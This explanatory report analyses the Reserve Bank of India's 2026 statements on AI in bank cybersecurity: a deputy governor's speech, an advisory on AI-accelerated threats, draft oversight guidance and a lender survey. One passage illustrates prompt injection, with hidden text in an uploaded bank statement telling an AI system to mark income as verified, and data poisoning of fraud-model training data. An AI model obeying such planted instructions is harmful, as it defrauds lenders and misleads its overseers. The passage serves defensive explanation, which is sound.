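# The Reserve Bank of India's September 2026 bulletin on AI as a cyber risk and a defence for banks

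## What the bulletin said and what standing it has

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) is India's central bank and supervises its banks. Three claims about artificial intelligence (AI) and bank security are associated with the September 2026 issue of its monthly bulletin, published on Friday 25 September: AI helps attackers, AI helps banks defend themselves, and people must keep exercising judgement however advanced the technology becomes. Rohit Jain, an RBI deputy governor, made all three in a speech in Mumbai the day before, "From Digital Banking to Resilient Banking". The full text is in the RBI's *Speeches from RBI*, its feed of officials' addresses. It is less certain whether the September issue reprinted the speech.

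The RBI has several reasons to care about the security of banks. Its Governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said in October 2026 that the RBI Act of 1934 gives it no explicit duty to keep the financial system stable, but that the duty is implicit in its other functions. It regulates and supervises banks, non-bank lenders and payment systems (the firms under its supervision are its "regulated entities"). It insures deposits and, as lender of last resort, lends to banks in a liquidity crisis. It also runs two payment systems, one for large sums and one for retail transfers, so it has its own computers to defend.

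### Which item made the claims

The bulletin is a compilation with many authors. The August 2026 issue of the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Bulletin* (2026) contained the latest monetary policy statement, six speeches, one article called "State of the Economy" and statistics. The November issue contained six speeches, four articles and statistical tables (Reserve Bank of India, 2026). A statement attributed to the bulletin may therefore come from a deputy governor, or from economists writing under a notice that the views are their own.

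Jain's speech is the best candidate for the September item because it closely matches the three claims and the RBI regularly reprints its officials' speeches, but this is an inference. "State of the Economy" looks like a poor fit. The news agency IANS's report on the issue's release, *Indian economy performing strongly despite external headwinds* (2026), covers growth, inflation, trade, liquidity and foreign exchange reserves but does not mention AI. The report is short, though, and may have left AI out.

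Jain spoke on a Thursday and the issue came out on the Friday, which is quick for a reprint. The speech is not in the November issue, so if the RBI had reprinted it by then, it did so in September or October. Another possible source is Jain's warning about banks' growing dependence on the same cloud and AI-model providers, which लारांश (2026) reported on 9 September in *RBI fintech risks*. That warning concerned the risk that one shared dependency could disrupt many institutions at once, not attackers and defenders using AI against each other. Until the question can be settled from the September contents list, it is safest to attribute the words to Jain rather than to the bulletin.

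Two other AI speeches, Malhotra's "Winning in the AI Era" and Deputy Governor Shirish Chandra Murmu's "A Vision for Responsible AI, Resilient Banking", are easy to mistake for this one. Both appeared in the August 2026 issue. The September 2025 issue of the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Bulletin* (2025), which had one speech and seven articles, is also a different publication.

### Jain's argument

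Jain began with the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), through which Indians send money between bank accounts by phone. By his figures, it accounts for 49 per cent of the world's real-time payment transactions. In August 2026 it handled 24.9 billion transactions worth about ₹30.15 trillion. (He put this at nearly 790 million a day, but 24.9 billion divided by 31 days is about 803 million.) At that scale, he argued, a technology failure can spread from one institution to its customers and counterparties, and potentially to the wider financial system. A bank with plenty of capital can still fail its customers if they cannot reach their money. He concluded that banks should take the risks in how they build their technology as seriously as the traditional risks on their balance sheets.

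He then went through four past failures:

- In 2016 attackers compromised systems at a neighbouring country's central bank that were connected to SWIFT, the network over which banks send one another payment instructions. Jain did not name the country, but the case is recognisably Bangladesh's.
- In 2017 a breach at Equifax, the American credit bureau, exposed sensitive personal and credit information.
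- In 2018 attackers compromised an Indian cooperative bank's ATM switch, the system that handles cash-machine requests, and went on to misuse SWIFT.
- In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike caused widespread disruption without any attack at all.

These cases support his argument about resilience well, but they give little support to the claim that AI helps attackers, because AI plays no part in any of them as he described them. He did not say how many attacks were AI-enabled (meaning that AI did part of the work, such as finding flaws, writing code or imitating a person) or estimate the losses from them. The speech is therefore evidence of what a senior supervisor believes about AI, and support for that belief has to come from elsewhere.

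One lesson Jain drew from Equifax was the need for timely patching. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use, and a patch is the repair. For example, a flaw in a bank's website might let a customer see someone else's statement by changing a few digits in the web address. Even after the software's supplier issues a patch, the bank remains exposed until its staff have tested and installed it. Jain wanted banks to deal with such vulnerabilities according to their severity and likely impact.

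Jain observed that attackers often don't target the strongest technical defence. They may do better by going after a weak identity check, a weak connection to another firm, or a person. Social engineering means deceiving people into giving access, information or money. For example, a caller can pretend to work in a bank's fraud department and talk a customer into reading out a one-time password, without breaking any software. Jain said AI helps attackers largely with social engineering. Voice cloning and deepfakes make impersonation more convincing, and AI lets a fraudster personalise messages to many people at once.

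He also listed APIs among the points of exposure. An API, or application programming interface, is a software link that lets a bank's systems exchange data and instructions with those of other firms. When a customer applies for a loan through an app and agrees to share bank statements, the lender's system can fetch them through an API in seconds. An attacker who has compromised the lender could use the same link to reach the bank's data. This is part of what Jain meant when he argued that a bank's technology risk no longer stops at its own perimeter.

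Jain asked banks to detect suspicious patterns as well as suspicious transactions. Criminals use mule accounts, for example, to receive stolen money and pass it on (the example is not Jain's). One payment of ₹9,000 from a stranger into a student's account looks ordinary, but forty in an afternoon, each moved on within minutes, look suspicious. Checking each payment separately would not catch this, and the onward transfers may go to other banks, so Jain's proposal depends on institutions sharing information.

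Jain's key statement on AI, in the text the Reserve Bank of India published, is that it "can be both an instrument of attack and a powerful tool of defence". He said attackers can use it to scale up phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away credentials), impersonation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. He emphasised the volume of attacks and did not claim that AI makes new kinds of attack possible. Banks, he said, can use it to watch for threats continuously, notice unusual behaviour and respond to incidents automatically. He wanted them to do this together, with centralised threat intelligence, so that the sector contains a new threat before it hits one bank after another.

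Since both sides have similar tools, Jain thought the advantage might go to the institution that governs its technology with the most discipline and foresight. This is plausible for a bank choosing between careful and careless deployment, but less obvious for a bank defending against attackers. If a criminal and a bank find the same vulnerability at the same time, the criminal can use it immediately, while the bank has to obtain a patch and check that it does not break the payment system. Good governance can shorten that delay but not remove it, and some of the checks it requires may lengthen it.

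How much this matters depends on the kind of AI, and Jain did not distinguish between kinds. A model that scores card payments for signs of fraud does only that job, while a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, can do many. A bank's engineers could use a frontier model to search their payment software for vulnerabilities, and so could a thief with a copy of the software.

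The claim about people is also looser than it first appears, because most of the advice behind it would be sound for a bank that used no AI. Jain said that "human judgement remains essential", and explained that employees must be able to recognise social engineering, challenge unusual requests, handle privileged access responsibly and respond well during an incident. Boards and senior managers must know enough about technology to question assumptions and to ask whether anyone has really tested the recovery plans.

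Jain dealt with supervision of the AI separately. Automated outputs can influence credit decisions, fraud alerts, prices and customers' access to services, so he asked for validation, monitoring, human oversight and clear accountability. He did not ask for a human in the loop in the strict sense, where a person must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Such a rule would be hard to reconcile with the automated response he recommended a few sentences later. If a system detects at two in the morning that someone is emptying customers' accounts, the bank can let it freeze the accounts at once or wait for an officer to approve while the money leaves. Jain wanted both speed and oversight, and he did not explain which should take priority in such a case.

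He finished with ten "key requirements" for managing technology and cyber risk. They include keeping track of all systems and exposures, replacing or repairing old technology in time, controlling who has access to what, managing outside suppliers, learning from incidents and testing recovery. None mentions AI. "Requirements" is a strong word for them, since none has a deadline or a numerical threshold.

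### Standing

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) ends its press releases for the *RBI Bulletin* with a disclaimer. According to the release for the August 2026 issue, the views in the "Bulletin article" are the authors' and do not represent the RBI's. The September 2025 release has the same notice for seven articles, and both notices refer only to articles. If the September 2026 item is Jain's speech, a notice in this form does not apply to it, and readers may take its claims as the public position of a deputy governor speaking in that role. If the claims came from "State of the Economy" instead, the usual notice would cover them, even though news reports routinely introduce that article's findings with "the Bulletin said".

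Jain's speech is not law, even though it carries no disclaimer. The RBI binds banks by issuing directions, which section 35A of the Banking Regulation Act, 1949, obliges them to follow, and it can fine those that do not. Binding rules can be specific enough for a supervisor to check. For example, the RBI's microfinance framework limits a borrowing household's monthly repayments to 50 per cent of its income, which a supervisor can verify from a loan file. Jain asked banks to address their vulnerabilities "in a timely manner" but did not define timely, so compliance cannot be checked in the same way. Ignoring his speech would not itself break any rule, though the same conduct might breach an existing direction.

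Banks still have reason to take note, since the RBI can tell individual firms its views well before it issues a general rule. Malhotra gave an example at a press conference on 7 October 2026. During supervision, the RBI had repeatedly told individual non-bank lenders that they could not offer revolving credit, which lets a customer borrow again after repaying. It later published draft directions on the subject for all of them, and it was still considering the comments it had received. A deputy governor's speech may similarly be a sign of what supervisors will ask about on their next visit, but a bank's legal duties on cyber risk are set out in the RBI's directions, including those it issued to commercial banks in 2026.

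## What the RBI has told banks to do about AI

On 27 April 2026, about five months before Jain's speech, the RBI sent commercial banks (including small finance banks and payments banks) an advisory on AI-enabled attacks, "AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards". It sent a second advisory with the same name to non-bank payment system operators on 1 June. The advisories were prompted by Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find unknown flaws in software. Days before the first advisory, ministers had met the banks to discuss the misuse of new AI models, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026).

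The detailed accounts of the advisory come from consultants, not from the RBI. The fullest is KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), a clause-by-clause summary from a firm that also sells help with compliance. Because it paraphrases the advisory, a word like "accelerated" may be KPMG's rather than the RBI's, and one word can change what a bank has to do.

### The advisory's controls

The threats in the advisory are similar to those Jain later listed in September. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards* (2026), a shorter note, describes attackers using AI to scout targets at scale, find vulnerabilities faster, automate malware and write more convincing phishing messages. Neither KPMG document includes figures for how often this happens or tests of whether the safeguards work. The advisory is good evidence of what the RBI expects from banks, but it doesn't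 show that complying will make them safer.

Clause 4 has six parts on defending the bank's systems. Banks should periodically assess how AI changes the risks to their critical systems (4.1). They should design those systems as if an intruder were already inside, and check every access request, even those from the bank's own network (4.2). With that design, malware on a teller's computer should not be able to reach the payment system. Banks should also find and patch vulnerabilities faster (4.3). They should watch for AI-accelerated attacks, rewrite their incident plans to allow for such attacks, and rehearse with drills and "red teams", people the bank authorises to attack it as a criminal would (4.4).

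The last two parts concern staff. Banks should strengthen their controls against AI-written phishing, fraudulent phone calls and deepfakes, and run simulations so that employees see fakes before a real attack (4.5). Staff should use AI tools for security work only under approved arrangements (4.6). For example, an engineer who pastes the bank's firewall settings into a public chatbot gives them to an outside company.

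Clause 5 covers the AI that banks use themselves. It has 13 parts:

| Clause | What a bank should do, as KPMG summarises it |
| --- | --- |
| 5.1 | Write an AI governance and security framework, and review it regularly |
| 5.2 | Sort AI systems by risk and give each one an owner, from approval to retirement |
| 5.3 | Build and connect AI systems securely, and keep an inventory of the material ones |
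| 5.4 | Control access and protect data where AI systems handle sensitive information |
| 5.5 | Guard against attacks on the AI itself, and validate its output before production use |
| 5.6 | Monitor material AI systems and compare their outputs with expected outcomes |
| 5.7 | Control material changes, including changes to suppliers' AI services |
| 5.8 | Log inputs, outputs, model decisions and access, so that investigators can trace them |
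| 5.9 | Prepare fallbacks and recovery, with human oversight and override in customer-facing AI |
| 5.10 | Treat AI agents with system access as privileged users, with minimal access and approval gates |
| 5.11 | Assess the risks of AI that other firms supply |
| 5.12 | Set a policy for how staff and suppliers use AI tools, and monitor their use |
| 5.13 | Audit and test material AI systems, and train staff, managers and the board |

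In prompt injection, one of the attacks in 5.5, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, a loan applicant could upload a bank statement with invisible text telling the system to mark the income as verified. In data poisoning, also in 5.5, the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, perhaps by getting mule accounts labelled "legitimate" into the training data.

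The clause on human oversight, part (b) of 5.9, is narrower than its title suggests. 5.9 is about resilience and continuity, and KPMG connects the clause with web apps, mobile apps and chatbots. The dangers KPMG lists under 5.9 are disrupted services and a slow response to abnormal AI behaviour, so the override looks like a way for staff to take over when a system goes wrong. If a chatbot starts quoting the wrong loan balances, an employee should be able to switch it off and send customers to the call centre. That does not require a person to review each answer. The approval gates in 5.10 come closer to such a requirement, since an AI agent would need approval before changing a security setting, though KPMG does not specify that the approver must be a person.

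### Whether the advisory binds

The RBI's Department of Supervision issued the advisory, and KPMG cites no statutory power for it. The advisory's standing became less clear on 31 July 2026, when the department consolidated its instructions. The RBI's press release, *Reserve Bank of India issues Consolidated Supervisory Directions* (2026), announced 64 Master Directions that would be the "sole library" of the department's instructions. An RBI circular of the same day, *Consolidation of Supervisory Instructions* (2026), repealed 628 older instructions.

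The RBI's *Commercial Banks – Cybersecurity, Technology: Risk, Resilience and Assurance Framework* Directions (2026) set out the new rules on cyber risk for commercial banks. They are binding under section 35A and took effect at once, but none of their 233 paragraphs mentions AI.

The RBI may not regard the advisory as an "instruction", or it may have repealed it with the rest. The most natural explanation seems to be that the advisory came too late to be included, because the RBI published the drafts of the new Directions on 8 April, 19 days before the advisory went out, and consolidated existing instructions "as is". One hint that the RBI does count advisories as instructions is paragraph 139, which requires banks to pass on "regulatory instructions (including circulars / advisories / alerts)" to the firms that run their ATM switches. Even if the RBI did repeal the advisory, a saving clause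 keeps anything done under a repealed instruction subject to that instruction's terms.

Whether the advisory is binding makes little difference for much of clause 4, because the binding Directions already require banks to patch promptly, monitor their systems and rehearse for incidents. It matters more for clause 5. The Directions' general rules on new technology, suppliers and privileged access would cover some AI systems, but they include nothing specific on prompt injection, AI agents or human override. On those subjects, a commercial bank has only the advisory, which a supervisor may ask about.

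### The 30 June gap assessment

In practice, the RBI required banks to act on the advisory. Outlook Business, citing the newspaper *Business Standard*, reported in June that banks and other regulated entities had until the end of the month to complete a board-approved gap assessment and submit a time-bound action plan. The gap assessment compares a bank's existing controls with those in the advisory. KPMG proposes doing this layer by layer, from the customer's app down through the models and data to the servers and logs.

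It is unclear how many firms the deadline covered. The news reports refer to regulated entities in general, while KPMG lists only commercial banks and non-bank payment operators as recipients of the advisory. If the payment operators had the same deadline, they had 29 days after receiving the advisory to get their boards to approve a plan.

According to Outlook Business, the work included setting up a structured cybersecurity framework, assessing AI-focused risks, identifying vulnerabilities and reducing them where necessary. All About Fintech (2026), a practitioner's newsletter, argues that the plan must also give named people deadlines for particular systems, and that the board must see what the tests found and not just what they will cover. This is sensible advice, but it is the newsletter's interpretation of "time-bound". The newsletter also lists AI-led adversarial testing, in which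 the bank uses AI to attack its own defences, as one of three core obligations. KPMG's summary includes red-team exercises and breach simulations but no requirement that AI carry them out.

The board was the first check on the assessment, and the RBI was the second. Neither Outlook Business nor KPMG mentions an outside auditor reviewing it in between, so the quality of what the RBI received depended heavily on how hard directors questioned their managers. The newsletter predicted that most banks would meet the deadline with papers that described the threat accurately but revealed almost nothing about whether the bank could defend itself. VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026) reported that by late October the RBI was asking lenders for proof that they complied with existing rules.

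#### One control from gap to proof

An imaginary bank can illustrate clause 4.3, which covers patching. Its internet banking login page uses an open-source software library. The bank's inventory lists the server but not the library, and its policy allows 30 days to install critical patches.

In KPMG's summary, the advisory calls for faster patching of critical and exposed systems, an up-to-date inventory and a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components inside a program. A bank that lacks these measures may not realise that a published flaw in a software library affects it, and may stay exposed for another month after it finds out.

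Next the bank needs to set its own deadline. KPMG's summary uses the word "accelerated", and paragraph 58 of the Directions requires banks to apply patches "expeditiously", but neither gives a number of days. The RBI does set fixed times elsewhere, such as requiring banks to report a cyber incident within six hours of detecting it. For example, the board could approve a plan with two commitments that a supervisor can check. The plan would name the manager of the web servers, who would finish component lists for all internet-facing systems by 31 August and, from 30 September, install emergency patches on those systems within three days.

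Dated records can prove that a bank has patched a flaw. Suppose the developers of a software library release a critical patch on 5 October. The bank's component list shows that its login page uses the library. A change record shows who tested and who approved the patch, and that it went live on 7 October. A new scan of the live system no longer finds the flaw. The bank must also scan its disaster recovery site, because paragraph 173 requires identical patches at both sites.

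The Directions also require independent experts to scan critical customer-facing systems for vulnerabilities at least every six months and to try to break into them at least once a year. Every quarter, two committees, one of them a board committee, must receive a report on which findings the bank has closed. Minutes of a board meeting that approved a new patching policy would not show whether the bank had carried it out.

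The patch may also break the login page. Paragraph 98 requires the bank to assess the business impact of installing a patch and of not installing it, and to have a way to reverse a failed change. If the bank decides to wait, it needs an exception with a justification, a duration, an approver and periodic review by senior officers. This is likely to go wrong with old systems. All About Fintech argues that small Indian banks cannot patch a large part of their technology at a modern pace, because the vendor no longer supports it or the bank cannot tolerate the downtime. Such a bank could keep its paperwork in order by renewing the same exception every quarter without fixing the flaw.

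### Human judgement in the speeches and the draft guidance

Sixteen days before the advisory, the deputy governor Swaminathan (2026) gave a speech, *AI in finance*, at a university in Thanjavur. He welcomed the changes AI could make to how customers deal with their bank, how lenders assess small businesses without formal accounts, how banks spot fraud, and how supervisors find early signs of trouble. His concerns were bias, opacity, misuse of data, models that are flawed or too similar to each other, and cyberattacks. He said AI must not change stewardship, trust or responsibility, and the first of his five principles was that human responsibility "must remain central".

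Swaminathan said a bank cannot hand its responsibility to an algorithm or a vendor, and must be able to explain why it refused a loan or froze an account. This principle concerns who answers for a decision, not who makes it. A bank could satisfy it with a system that rejects 2,000 loan applications a day without any employee reading them, provided the bank could explain each refusal and accepted the blame for the wrong ones.

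The Governor, Malhotra (2026), asked for more in *Winning in the AI Era*, his address to a banking conference in Mumbai on 11 August. He called the erosion of human judgement and accountability perhaps the most important of seven risks. He defined meaningful oversight as the ability to explain, intervene and, where necessary, override, and said banks need it wherever an AI system's error could cause material harm to a customer or to financial stability. The 2,000 refusals would probably not pass this test unless someone could step in and reverse them. Malhotra did not say whether that person must act before the decision takes effect or may correct it afterwards, and Jain also left this open in September.

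Eight days later, Murmu spoke at a television channel's banking summit (*A Vision for Responsible AI, Resilient Banking*, 2026). According to Outlook Money's *Banks Need AI, Alternative Data To Reach Credit Invisibles*, he urged banks to use AI and alternative data to lend to people with no credit record, and to put safeguards in place as they expand. These loans are hard for a person to judge. A loan officer can usually compare a score with a salary slip or audited accounts. If the score comes from utility payments and phone use, the officer has much less to check it against and may simply agree with it.

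The RBI's most developed text on the subject is its draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*. It covers far more kinds of firm than the advisory, including co-operative banks, non-bank lenders and credit bureaus. Its definition of "model" is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that a lender uses to set interest rates, and it would certainly include a fraud detector.

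Paragraphs 60 to 63 of the draft cover human oversight. A firm should have a human in the loop, a human "on the loop" (watching the system and able to step in), or another form of oversight. It should be able to override, suspend or switch off a model, and people should periodically review the model's outputs. The overseers should understand the model well enough to challenge it. The firm should also account for decision fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and learn from past overrides and near misses.

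This is more realistic about how oversight can fail than the speeches are, because a tired or deferential reviewer provides little protection. It still leaves the main choice to the firm, since the wording would allow either a person who approves every decision or one who watches a dashboard. The draft also uses "should" almost throughout, and the RBI's Directions prevail where the two conflict. In a brief, the Data Security Council of India (DSCI, 2026), an industry body, makes the draft sound stricter by telling firms that every AI deployment "must" include such arrangements. The RBI released the draft on 24 June and closed the consultation on 24 July, according to *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control*, an article by the security vendor Indusface. Malhotra was still calling it a draft in August.

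### The FREE-AI report and what the RBI has taken from it

Much of this goes back to a committee that the RBI set up on 26 December 2024 to develop a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI, or FREE-AI. The committee's report, which the RBI published in August 2025, contains seven principles, including "People First" and "Innovation over Restraint", and 26 recommendations to regulators, industry and regulated entities. One recommendation, according to Mondaq's legal summary *RBI's move toward ethical and responsible AI in financial sector*, is that firms train their boards to govern AI. The committee also wanted each firm to have a board-approved AI policy, an inventory of its AI systems and a red-teaming programme.

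The RBI has so far adopted these proposals mostly in non-binding forms. In his August speech, Malhotra named the inventory, the board-approved policy and red-teaming among five "immediate priorities", along with explaining decisions that materially affect customers and preserving human oversight. He also said that the RBI's approach to AI rests on both the committee's recommendations and the draft guidance. The April advisory also includes the inventory and board training.

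The committee also suggested AI-specific additions to the RBI's existing Master Directions. The July cyber Directions for commercial banks would have been an obvious place for some of them, but the RBI used those Directions only to consolidate existing instructions and deferred suggestions that went further for separate examination. In the draft guidance, the RBI notes that it may issue further requirements for AI models later, as its strategy document Utkarsh 2029 indicates.

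### Weighing adoption against caution

The RBI wants banks to adopt AI. Malhotra told them in August that they needed to use it, and gave five reasons: cheaper and wider lending, better service, inclusion through Indian-language voice interfaces, lower costs, and fraud detection. He said that only machine-learning models can keep up with fraudsters who adapt faster than a bank can rewrite its rules. At a meeting on 14 July, he had asked bank chiefs to combine more use of AI with strong cybersecurity, IANS reported in *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity* (2026).

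The seven risks he named were the loss of human judgement, opacity, bias, dependence on a few AI providers, vendors whom the bank cannot properly hold to account, privacy, and attacks on the AI itself. Some of these risks follow directly from the benefits. For example, lending on alternative data means collecting more of it, and he warned in the same speech that banks would always be tempted to feed their systems more data than necessary.

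The conflict is sharper over fraud, where Malhotra praised models that learn continuously from transactions. Under the draft guidance, a firm should strictly justify letting a model update itself, limit what can change automatically and monitor it more often. After a material change, the model has to be validated and approved again, and the board's risk committee must approve it if it is high-risk. A fraud model that retrains every night could comply only if the bank had decided in advance which changes were too small to count as material. Allowing larger changes would help the model keep up with criminals' methods, but the version in use would have been checked less.

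Malhotra argued that innovation and safety are "complementary requirements", not opposing goals. That may be true over the long run, since a bank that customers don't trust will make little progress with AI, but it doesn't help a manager choose between two settings of a fraud model now.

The draft guidance comes closest to a rule for such choices. A firm should weigh a model's drawbacks and benefits before introducing it (paragraph 26), though the paragraph gives examples only of drawbacks, such as unfairness and bias. The firm should use AI only where it can manage the risk effectively (paragraph 50), and limit its use of a third-party model if the provider will not disclose enough about it (paragraph 51). If a model's risk exceeds what the board has agreed to accept, the firm should add controls, restrict the model, fix it or retire it, and report to the risk committee (paragraph 14). The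 binding Directions also require a bank to document any trade-off between risk and cost in the design of its IT systems, so that supervisors can assess it.

This gives banks a procedure for making the decision but no standard for what to decide. Suppose that one fraud model would prevent ₹40 lakh (₹4 million) more theft a month than another, but would also freeze 500 more innocent customers' accounts because of false positives (legitimate payments or events that a detection system flags as suspect). Under the RBI's documents, the bank's board must set a limit on risk, the bank must be able to explain the freezes, and someone must be able to reverse them, but the documents give no way to tell whether 500 more freezes are too many.

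Malhotra defended this approach by arguing that a large bank with its own models and a small one using a vendor's product face different risks. A single number for both would probably be wrong for at least one. The drawback is that each bank has to pick its own number and may find out only at an inspection, perhaps after a large fraud or many complaints, that its supervisor would have picked a different one.

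## Surveys of banks' readiness for AI-enabled attacks

On 30 June 2026, when the gap assessments were due, the RBI published a cyber survey of 43 Indian lenders in a box in *Macrofinancial Risks* (2026), the first chapter of its June Financial Stability Report. The lenders ranked AI-enabled attacks as their leading cyber risk for the next 12 months. Most rated their preparations for them as "Developing" or "Intermediate", and a smaller share as "Mature".

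The Financial Stability Report has more institutional weight than a deputy governor's speech. According to the Reserve Bank of India's press release *RBI releases the Financial Stability Report, June 2026* (2026), the report reflects the collective assessment of a sub-committee of the Financial Stability and Development Council, which brings together India's financial regulators. None of the eight highlights in the press release concerns cyber risk.

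### The 43 lenders and their answers

The survey covered 33 scheduled commercial banks, a category that includes India's main banks, and 10 "upper layer" non-bank lenders, which are large firms that the RBI regulates more strictly than smaller ones. The RBI calls the participants "major" but doesn't explain how it chose them or how many others declined. It also doesn't give their share of the market, whereas for a separate survey on personal loans in the same chapter, it says the ten participating banks held 89 per cent of such loans. No co-operative banks took part, although one of Jain's four cases was an attack on a co-operative bank. The results therefore describe the industry's larger firms, which probably have the biggest security budgets.

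The RBI paraphrases its survey questions and does not say when it asked them. Some covered the year to March 2026, so the lenders probably answered between April and June. It would help to know whether they answered before or after the RBI's advisory of 27 April.

The table lists the main answers for which the RBI gives a share. The last column converts each share into a number of lenders, assuming all 43 answered.

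| Answer | Share | Lenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than three-quarters of customer transactions are digital | 79% | 34 |
| Current cyber risk is "very low" to "moderate" | 98% | 42 |
| Cyber risk rose moderately or significantly in a year | Nearly a third | 13 or 14 |
| IT spending was below 5% of revenue in 2025–26 | 81% | 35 |
| IT and cybersecurity staff grew in the year to March 2026 | About 67% | 29 |
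| Cybersecurity's share of IT spending rose over three financial years | 71% | 30 or 31 |
| The lender depends partly or substantially on vendors for security work | 93% | 40 |
| Critical services have no or low exposure to obsolete or unpatchable systems | 93% | 40 |
| Geopolitical uncertainty has made cyberattacks likelier | 42% | 18 |

Almost all the exact percentages match a whole number of lenders out of 43. The exception, 71 per cent, fits 30 out of 42, so one lender may have skipped that question. This pattern suggests that the RBI counted every lender equally, whatever its size. If so, the 98 per cent would be the same whether the one dissenter was the largest or the smallest lender surveyed. That figure also combines several answers, so it would not change if all 42 other lenders had chosen "moderate".

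The spending figures are hard to interpret. The RBI cautions that IT spending varies with a lender's business model, its outsourcing and the timing of big projects. It suggests comparing spending with international benchmarks but provides none. A rise in cybersecurity's share of the IT budget also may not reflect much extra spending. If a lender cuts its IT budget from ₹100 crore to ₹80 crore and leaves security at ₹8 crore, the share rises from 8 to 10 per cent.

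### Where the lenders were strong and weak

The RBI concluded that lenders had "robust practices" in key areas, particularly vulnerability assessment and penetration testing of critical systems. Testers look for known flaws in a vulnerability assessment and try to break in during a penetration test. The RBI also found that lenders had mature processes for reporting serious incidents to regulators and their own boards. It wanted lenders to improve staff awareness and training, as well as forensic readiness, which is the ability to preserve evidence and work out what an attacker did. The RBI gives no percentages for these four findings.

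Most of the strong areas are ones where a bank must complete a specific task by a deadline. The RBI's Directions set time limits for penetration tests and incident reports, and a bank can show a supervisor the dated documents. It is harder to show that a cashier would recognise a cloned voice. A bank can record how many employees finished an online course without learning how many would refuse an urgent transfer if the caller sounded like the managing director.

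The weakness in staff awareness is therefore more worrying than its brief mention in the box suggests. Jain expected AI to help attackers mainly by deceiving people, and a good penetration test of the payment system does little to stop an employee handing over a password. The RBI notes that human behaviour is among the most exploited entry points.

The damage from poor forensic readiness appears after a bank has restored service. If a bank finds malware on a server and immediately wipes and reinstalls the server, customers get their service back quickly, but the bank may have destroyed the only record of how the intruder got in. Without that record, it can't tell whether the same route is still open or warn other banks about it. Jain's proposal for shared threat intelligence depends on banks having accurate information to share.

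#### Dependence on vendors

The lenders ranked third-party dependence and supply chain risk together as the second most important cyber risk. Ninety-three per cent use vendors for security work such as threat intelligence, incident response and running a security operations centre, where analysts watch a bank's systems for signs of intrusion. Three-quarters reported moderate to very high dependence on outside technology providers for critical applications.

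A specialist firm that watches 50 lenders will see more attacks than any one of them could, and may do the job better, so using a vendor is not in itself a sign of poor preparation. The RBI's concern, which Jain also raised in September, is that many lenders share a few providers. Lenders also buy in vulnerability assessment, so some of the "robust practices" behind the survey's good results may be the vendors'. If a testing firm overlooks a type of flaw, all the lenders that use it will report a clean test.

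The answers on old technology look surprisingly good next to All About Fintech's pessimism about patching, but both could be right. The RBI asked major lenders about critical services, while the newsletter covered small banks and their systems as a whole. Lenders may also define "low" exposure differently. One unsupported server in an inventory of 3,000 may seem minor, but not if it connects the bank to a payment network.

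#### AI-specific preparation

The RBI says the lenders are at different stages of "formalisation and implementation" in preparing for AI-enabled attacks. The lenders classified themselves, and the RBI does not define "Developing", "Intermediate" or "Mature" in the box. One bank might choose "Intermediate" because its board has approved an AI threat policy. Another might choose "Developing" because it has no such policy, yet could well be safer because it has rehearsed deepfake calls with every branch manager.

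Still, the modest self-ratings are probably the most believable part of the survey, since they are not flattering. Lenders gave them before most could have carried out the plans that the RBI demanded by the end of June, so the ratings are a better guide to where the banks started than to their readiness in December.

### What the ranking measures

The RBI calls AI-enabled threats the "leading perceived risk" in the box, but "the most important near-term challenge" in the main text of the chapter. Omitting "perceived" makes the second claim stronger than a survey of opinion can support.

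A ranking puts worries in order but does not measure their size. A bank that expects a serious AI-enabled attack once in 50 years and a serious vendor failure once in 60 could rank AI-enabled attacks first, and so could a bank that expects an AI-enabled attack every month. This is why 42 of 43 lenders could rate their cyber risk as moderate or lower while the group ranked AI-enabled attacks first.

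"Risk" could also mean the chance of an attack, the damage it would do, or both, and the RBI doesn't say which it asked about. The categories overlap as well. If a criminal uses AI to write a convincing email to a vendor's engineer and gets into a bank through the vendor, the attack belongs under both of the top two risks, so lenders thinking of this same attack might have chosen either.

The ranking also doesn't measure how often AI-enabled attacks happen or succeed. A bank often cannot tell whether a fraudster used AI to write a message, so its own experience is only a rough guide. Its worry may also come partly from events such as the ministers' meeting with banks in April and the RBI's advisory. A risk officer who filled in the survey a few weeks later would have had good reason to put AI first even if the bank had seen no such attacks. The answer could still be right, but if the 43 lenders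 were reacting to the same warning, their answers are not independent evidence that the warning was correct.

### Answering the supervisor

The RBI can inspect and fine the institutions it surveyed, which gives them a reason to look prepared, and the box does not mention anonymity. But they also have a reason not to overstate their readiness, because an examiner might ask a bank that calls itself "Mature" to prove it. Most rated themselves somewhere in the middle, which may be the safest answer, so it is hard to know how much those ratings reflect caution rather than the institutions' honest views.

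The RBI supports the lenders' confidence by noting that they reported minimal disruption to critical services in 2025–26 and said they contained most incidents within 24 hours. These answers come from the same survey, so they are not an independent check. Disruption to services also doesn't capture the theft of customer records by quiet copying, which a bank with poor forensic readiness is less likely to detect. The RBI receives incident reports from banks throughout the year and could have compared them with the survey answers, but the box contains no such comparison.

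The Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce and Industry and the Indian Banks' Association surveyed 24 banks, including co-operative and small finance banks, on the outlook for January to June 2026. The banks considered cybersecurity their most pressing challenge, according to FinTech BizNews' *Cybersec* (2026), published eight days before the RBI's advisory. Their general worry about cyber risk was therefore not just something they told their supervisor, or a response to its advisory. The survey gives weaker support for the AI ranking, because the banks named AI as the development most likely to disrupt banking operations, which does not necessarily mean they saw it as a tool for attackers.

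### The Bank of England's survey

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, surveys financial firms twice a year about threats to the financial system. Its *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026) reports answers from 57 firms, 66 per cent of those asked, collected between 19 January and 16 February. The firms included banks, insurers, hedge funds, pension funds and some large non-financial companies. Executives in charge of risk management or treasury generally answered for their firms, and each firm's answer had equal weight.

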